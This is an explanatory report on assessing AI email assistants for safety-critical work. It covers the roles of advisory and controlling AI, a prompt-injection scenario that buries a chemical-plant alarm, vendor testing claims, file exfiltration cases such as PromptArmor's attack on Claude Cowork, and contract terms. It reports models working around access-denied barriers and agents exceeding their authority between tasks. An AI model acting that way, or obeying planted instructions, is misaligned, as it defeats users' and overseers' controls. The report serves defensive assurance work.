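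Flehmig and colleagues designed an AI system for refuelling ships with hydrogen, which burns in air at concentrations as low as 4%. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of error. Operators can then act before the gas reaches a dangerous concentration. If they don't, a separate shutdown system that doesn't use AI closes the valves.

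Flehmig and colleagues place their AI at level D. Level C seems more accurate, because TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecasts are meant to prevent shutdowns. But the most important part of the design is right, because the valves close at the same concentration whether the forecast is right or wrong. The AI also takes its input from sensors, so a stranger can't email it.

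An AI system has an advisory role if a person makes the decision and would still learn of a danger in time if the AI missed it. It has a controlling role if its output takes effect automatically, or if people would not find out what it had missed.

### One buried alarm

Suppose Ruth is the night engineer at a chemical plant and receives 300 messages during her shift. Her assistant can't send mail, delete anything or open files, but it sorts the messages by urgency, and Ruth reads the top 20.

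1. At 9 p.m., an attacker posing as a contractor's office writes that the contractor's staff will send practice reports overnight, as part of a drill, and that these can wait until morning.
2. At 2 a.m., one of the contractor's staff emails that he smelled solvent near a storage tank on his way out.
3. The assistant takes the first message into account and ranks the second one 140th.
4. Ruth reads her 20 messages and finds nothing wrong.

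In practice, the assistant decided what Ruth would know, so it had a controlling role. It looked like an adviser because she was free to open all 300 messages. It stayed within its permissions and took no action that anyone could have approved or refused. It also satisfied Meta's Rule of Two, because it changed no records and sent nothing out.

The same thing could happen without an attacker if the man had added that it was probably nothing.

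A separate model process could score each message, so that the drill notice could not affect the solvent report's score. The attacker could then send 20 false emergencies to push the real one off Ruth's list.

### What tired staff miss

The argument for giving Ruth an assistant anyway is that people miss things too, especially at 4 a.m. Suppose that, reading all 300 messages alone, she overlooks 5% of the urgent ones. The assistant overlooks 1% on an ordinary night and 50% when an attacker is trying to hide a message. If they make their mistakes independently, the share of urgent messages that both overlook depends on how she works:

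| How Ruth works | Ordinary night | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, no assistant | 5% | 5% |
| Reads everything, and the assistant flags urgent messages | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Skims everything, overlooking 30%, because she trusts the flags | 0.3% | 15% |
| Reads only the assistant's top 20 | 1% | 50% |

On ordinary nights, the assistant helps Ruth however she uses it. Even with the top-20 method, she would miss fewer urgent messages overall than she would alone, as long as attackers targeted fewer than about 8% of them. A plant that refuses all such help may therefore have more accidents.

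But averages are a poor guide, because an attacker would hide the message that matters most. If 100 plants used the same assistant, one well-tested email could also work at many of them on the same night, whereas 100 tired engineers would overlook different things. Having the assistant flag messages gives most of the benefit with much less danger, provided Ruth keeps reading carefully herself.

CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill to work without it. If a plant engineer uses an assistant to flag email, the plant can check for this by occasionally sending a harmless test message that the assistant leaves unflagged and seeing whether the engineer finds it. Flagging too many messages is also a problem, because false alarms distract operators and lead to further errors, according to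 the agencies.

If nobody has time to read 300 messages, the plant should stop sending safety warnings to a crowded mailbox.

### The protection that must remain

Whatever the assistant does, the plant needs protection that works when the assistant is wrong, hijacked or switched off:

- **Automatic shutdown:** conventional equipment stops the process at a fixed limit. The assistant can't change the limit or silence the alarm.
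- **A separate route for alarms:** the alarm system rings the engineer's phone and calls a second person if nobody answers within five minutes. Contractors have a number to call when they smell solvent.
- **Flags that only add:** ordinary software puts messages from the alarm system at the top of the inbox. The assistant can move other messages up but can't move or hide these.

With this protection in place, the plant should meet its safety target even if the assistant catches nothing, so nobody has to prove 300,000 hours without a failure. The plant still has to make sure the assistant does no harm. In IEC's example, if staff relied on an assistant so heavily that dangerous events became twice as common, the same safety function would allow one death every 400 years instead of every 800.

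To guard against missed cancers, a hospital can require a clinician to read every referral within, say, two working days, and use ordinary software to list any that nobody has opened. These checks take the place of an automatic shutdown, which isn't possible for a missed cancer.

### Verdicts by role

| Role | Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Searching manuals and old reports | Suitable with restrictions | Staff check the original before they act on an answer |
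| Flagging messages that staff still read | Suitable with restrictions | Flags only add, and alarms have their own route |
| Drafting permits, work orders and referrals | Suitable with restrictions | A qualified person checks the facts at their source before signing |
| Ranking or filtering that decides what staff read | Unsuitable | The verdict changes only if every safety message also reaches staff by a route the assistant can't affect |
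| Issuing permits, sending crews, closing alarms or changing equipment settings | Unsuitable | A qualified person or conventional safety equipment does this |

A supervisor has to check a draft permit against the pipe itself by walking to it, reading the pressure gauge and seeing the lock on the valve. If a contractor's email wrongly says that the line is drained, the assistant will copy the claim into the draft, and comparing the draft with the email won't reveal the error.

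## What vendors should have to demonstrate

A firm that buys an email assistant can't inspect most of it, because the model and the software around it usually run on the vendor's servers. Whether the assistant is suitable for sensitive work often depends on a control that only the vendor can build, such as a closed outbound route or an approval that nobody can fake. The buyer needs evidence that the control works, and should be able to check at least some of it.

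### Claims a buyer can test

Only attack success rates can support a vendor's claim that its model resists planted instructions, because that claim is about probability. A claim that the assistant cannot send mail to an unlisted address is about ordinary software, so a tester can check it directly by replacing the model with a short script that requests every forbidden action. With 30 tools and five forbidden calls for each, the script makes 150 calls, and the claim is false if any of them goes through.

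This test assumes a hostile model, which makes it harsher than most real attacks. But models sometimes work around barriers even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI tested how models reacted when an obstacle such as an access-denied error blocked a workplace task. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts, but a buyer needs proof that those safeguards would work.

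| Claim | Evidence | Disqualifying result |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolation** | | |
| The vendor has listed all content that can reach the model | The buyer plants a unique phrase in every folder, calendar, attachment and shared file, then asks about it | The phrase turns up from a source that is unlisted or switched off |
| The vendor has listed every outbound route, and the buyer can close each one | The hostile script tries links, images, saved files, running code and the vendor's own servers | Test data arrives by a closed or unlisted route |
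| Customers and sessions are separate | Testers plant text in one account or session and look for it in others | The text crosses over, including through memory |
| **Action control** | | |
| The list of tools is complete, and each has only the permissions it needs | An export from the running product, with a switch for each tool | An unlisted tool, or one that can't read mail without also being able to send it |
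| Software outside the model enforces the limits | The hostile script requests every forbidden action | Any of them runs |
| Nobody can forge an approval | The script tries to approve its own actions and to change their details after approval | Either attempt works |
| The off switch works at once | A timed test during a running task, with other tasks scheduled | Any new action starts after the switch |
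| The logs are complete | Testers compare the logs with a list of what they did | A missing action, or a log the assistant can edit |
| **Testing** | | |
| The vendor tested against adaptive attackers | A report on what the attackers knew and how they revised their attacks | Results only for a fixed list of attacks |
| The results describe the product on sale | Success rates by number of attempts, with safeguards on and off, for this product and its settings | A single average, or results for a different product |
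| The vendor retests after every change | Results for each new model before customers receive it | An unannounced change of model |

The list of outbound routes includes the vendor's own servers because attackers have used them. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, which can work on files in a user's folders, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a document that made the assistant send out confidential files. The files left through a connection to Anthropic's service, which the sandbox allowed, VentureBeat reports.

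The longer an assistant runs, the harder it is to keep its tasks apart. OpenAI tested this on dots, its always-on agents, which follow up on work by email and other channels. In the tests, what an agent was authorized to do often changed between tasks without anyone telling it. Testers flagged 8.6% of runs for exceeding the agent's authority when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the breaches was severe, but in some the agent carried information between unrelated tasks. An assistant that reads outside mail could carry an attacker's text into a session with broader permissions in the same way.

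OpenAI also changed the agents' instructions or permissions partway through a task. Dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where the permission change was explicit. That is encouraging, but 17 passes are also compatible with a failure rate of about 16%. The test measures whether the model stops when told to. It doesn't test an off switch, which has to work even if the model ignores the instruction to stop.

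TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. The theft of Marta's contract would have passed that check, so the software must also check whether the current task requires sending anything.

According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's agent has a separate system called Sentinel that decides whether to allow each action Muse proposes, block it or ask the user. A buyer would want to know whether Sentinel follows fixed rules or uses a model, since a planted message might fool a second model too. Muse also pays with a new card number for each purchase, SiliconANGLE reports. This means it can't leak the user's real card details, but it could still buy the wrong thing.

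David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. A log with the full input contains a copy of every email the assistant reads, so it needs the same protection as the mailbox.

If a vendor cannot demonstrate the control in a row, its assistant is unsuitable for uses that depend on that control. A firm that wants only newsletter summaries can accept an assistant whose approvals can be forged if the firm can turn off every action that needs approval.

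### What five vendors published in 2026

In the spring, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had disclosed about prompt injection and found that no two had measured the same thing. Some of these companies have since published more. The table also includes Microsoft.

| Vendor | Evidence published | Most useful addition for a buyer of an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attack success rates for four kinds of task, with attempt budgets and with safeguards on and off | A test of a mailbox connected to private files |
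| OpenAI | A Gray Swan result with safeguards on, and email attacks on dots | The same results with safeguards off |
| Google | Descriptions of its layers of defence | Attack success rates for Gemini in Gmail |
| Meta | Reports on its Muse Spark models that cover prompt injection | An email test of Muse with Sentinel on |
| Microsoft | Severity scores and repairs for flaws in Copilot | Attack success rates for Copilot with its filters on |

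Anthropic's disclosures are the most detailed, and they show how easily a buyer can misread a good number. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A different attacker, which had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, succeeded against the same model in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 18 with safeguards on. Anthropic considers the second attacker stronger than most real ones, who don't know the target's setup and risk detection with each attempt. That argument is fair for a firm with an unusual configuration, but less so for one with standard settings, which attackers can practise against.

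Buyers should compare vendors only on the same edition of a benchmark, because changes to the test can affect scores as much as changes to the model. Claude Opus 5's failure rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, probably because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

The model that answers may not be the one the buyer chose. When one of Anthropic's filters detects a possible cyber or biology risk, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in place of Fable 5.1. This switch happened in 23% of the benchmark runs and made no measurable difference to the attack success rate, but a buyer couldn't have known that without a test that included the older model. Safeguards can also differ. VentureBeat warns that the browser results for an earlier Claude model came from Anthropic's own products, and that customers who build on the bare model don't get the same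 protection.

OpenAI's disclosures improved during the year. In April, its GPT-5.5 card gave one robustness score for prompt injection, against attacks the company already knew. By September, OpenAI had sent 16,600 attack emails to dots, mixed with ordinary mail, and none succeeded. The attacking model had information about the agents' tools and their rules for asking permission. If every email counted as an independent attempt, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.02%. But the emails came from one attacking model in 100 batches, and counting each batch once raises the limit to 3%. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed its policies in response, and launched while it was still working on other known vulnerabilities, which it considered hard to exploit.

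Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* clearly describes the company's protections, including filters, the removal of suspicious links and requests for user confirmation. Google has also explained how it looks for new attacks on its office products. But VentureBeat found no absolute attack success rates for Gemini 3. Google knows how to measure them: SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

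Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a closed model, although VentureBeat listed Meta as having no card for one. The report acknowledges that the model is susceptible to adaptive prompt injection, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes tests of such attacks on its successor. Microsoft's severity scores rate how much damage a repaired flaw could have done, so they are little help in estimating how often the next attack will work.

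### Vendors' tests and independent ones

A vendor knows its product better than anyone and can give its testers access that outsiders lack. But it also chooses the test scenarios and which results to publish. Hiring an outside company helps only partly, because the vendor still pays for the test and often sets its scope.

Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic commissioned, recorded no successful attacks. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) then reported success rates of 60–80% against Opus 5 with an attack designed for that mode. The sample was small, and one working attack is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed on average. But the result, found by one independent researcher, disproves any claim that attacks on the product never work.

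Independent testers have their own interests and make mistakes. PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, advertises in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one to include a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan found that it had labelled some earlier runs on Claude models as runs without reasoning, although the models had reasoned before answering. Anthropic disclosed the error and published corrected results. A correction like that should increase a buyer's trust in a tester.

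For serious uses, a buyer should ask for both the vendor's own test, for depth, and a test by someone who is free to choose the attacks and publish the result. Small firms can share the cost. If a thorough test costs $60,000, thirty firms with the same assistant and similar settings would pay $2,000 each. Each firm still has to check its own settings, but it can plant phrases in folders and try the off switch in an afternoon.

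### What a vendor may keep secret

Vendors object that publishing weaknesses helps attackers. OpenAI released only a summary of its safeguards report for dots, partly because the full version contains details that attackers might use. The objection is partly valid, since a public list of outbound routes would have shortened Aim's months of work on EchoLeak.

Vendors have good reason to withhold the text of a working attack and any flaw they haven't repaired, but little reason to withhold success rates. An attacker who reads that 2% of attempts succeed still has to find one that does, while a buyer who doesn't know the rate can't judge the risk. The case for withholding the list of attack routes falls in between, and a vendor can show the list to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Some customers will leak it, so the controls should not depend on its secrecy.

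Buyers should count a missing test result as a failed one, because vendors will stop publishing bad numbers if buyers choose whichever vendor has none. In the spring, Anthropic published the highest attack success rate of the four companies, 31.5% of attempts on a browser agent without safeguards. VentureBeat pointed out that this looked like a liability even though the others had given no comparable figure.

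### What official texts require

The steps that David C recommends follow ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification from a European standards body. It sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to disposal. Its provisions include giving an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, testing it before release and after major updates, and keeping logs. Its successor, EN 304 223, is a full European standard. Both support several rows of the table, but neither sets a limit on how many attacks may succeed.

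Other official texts have similar limits:

- **NIST:** its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on securing AI agents in January 2026, and warned that agents may be open to hijacking, as VentureBeat reported. A request for information places no duty on vendors.
- **The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners:** their joint guidance, which would keep AI agents to low-risk tasks, is only advice.
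- **Germany and France:** in 2025 the two countries' cyber security agencies published design principles for language-model systems based on "zero trust", which means checking every user, component and request and trusting none by default. They advise against letting such systems run fully autonomously without human oversight.
- **The EU AI Act:** Article 15 is binding law. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

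Prompt injection fits the wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, although it isn't in the article's list of attacks. But Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An assistant that ranks job applications from a recruitment inbox would probably count, while one that summarises a buyer's mail usually would not.

A buyer can cite the ETSI standard in a tender so that vendors answer the same questions in the same terms. The buyer still has to set the pass marks, because a vendor could follow and document every principle and still sell an assistant that a carefully crafted email can hijack.

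### An assurance case for one mailbox

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It connects the separate test results to the decision the buyer has to make. Suppose Marta's firm wants an assistant to summarise a mailbox that receives only delivery notices. The main claim is that no planted email can make the assistant send a contract outside the firm. The argument has three parts and an assumption:

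1. **The assistant can't open contracts.** It signs in through its own account. Testers used that account to request 50 contracts, and the file store refused every time.
2. **If a contract reached the assistant anyway, it couldn't send it out.** A hostile script tried every outbound route, and the testers' server received nothing.
3. **Both remain true after updates.** The vendor repeats the tests before each release, and the firm repeats the first one every month.
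4. **Assumption: staff don't forward contracts to this mailbox.** A search found that they had done so twice in three months, so the firm set the mail server to reject attachments from colleagues.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's attack success rate, so a new model that is easier to fool would not weaken it. A new feature might weaken it by adding an outbound route. The argument also doesn't cover false delivery dates, which would need a separate claim and different evidence. Writing down the assumption led the firm to check it.

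The case should also state what would make it invalid. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask every vendor when its safety argument would fail, and gives Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as an example. Under one of the report's conditions, the argument would fail if fewer than 25 technical staff had meaningful insight into a model's behaviour. For Marta's mailbox, the conditions could be a new tool, a change to the account's permissions, or an outgoing request that nobody can explain.

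A thorough assurance case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a written safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Someone who gains nothing from the sale should therefore look for flaws in the argument before the firm relies on it.

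### Terms to put in the contract

Tests describe the product on the day of the test, while the contract covers what happens afterwards. A buyer of an assistant for sensitive work should ask for these terms:

- **Notice of flaws:** the vendor tells customers within three days of confirming a flaw that could expose their data. It need not explain the attack, only which feature to switch off.
- **Repair deadlines:** if the vendor hasn't repaired a serious flaw within 30 days, it disables the affected feature itself.
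- **Notice of model changes:** customers get the new test results 30 days ahead and may stay on the old model while they run their own tests. Urgent security fixes are exempt.
- **The right to test:** the customer, or a tester it hires, may attack its own copy of the product without breaching the terms of use, and may publish the findings after a repair.
- **Help after an attack:** the vendor keeps logs for a year and searches its own servers for signs of theft. Without that search, customers could miss a theft like those in ReLeak.
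- **Liability:** the vendor pays for losses caused by a control that didn't work as promised.

Early notice of a flaw may protect customers more than a fast repair. Some Copilot flaws took about 15 weeks to fix. A customer that learned of one on day three and switched the feature off would be exposed for 3 days instead of about 105.

Liability is the hardest contract term to negotiate, and vendors often cap it at a year's fees. If Marta's firm has 200 users at $30 a month, the cap is $72,000, less than the $84,000 invoice that a criminal tried to redirect. A vendor can reasonably refuse to insure every mistake a model makes, since it doesn't control what the customer connects, but it has less reason to refuse when a control it described as certain fails. If it says the assistant can't send mail to unlisted addresses, it should agree to cover the losses if the assistant does.

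A government department or a large bank may get most of these terms. A firm of 200 people will usually have to accept the standard contract, and it should treat any missing term like a failed row in the table. If the contract doesn't require the vendor to report flaws, the firm should assume that the assistant always has one the firm doesn't know about, and keep the assistant away from anything it can't risk losing. Even a generous contract can't replace a working control where the harm would be irreversible, since compensation doesn't help an informant whose name has leaked.
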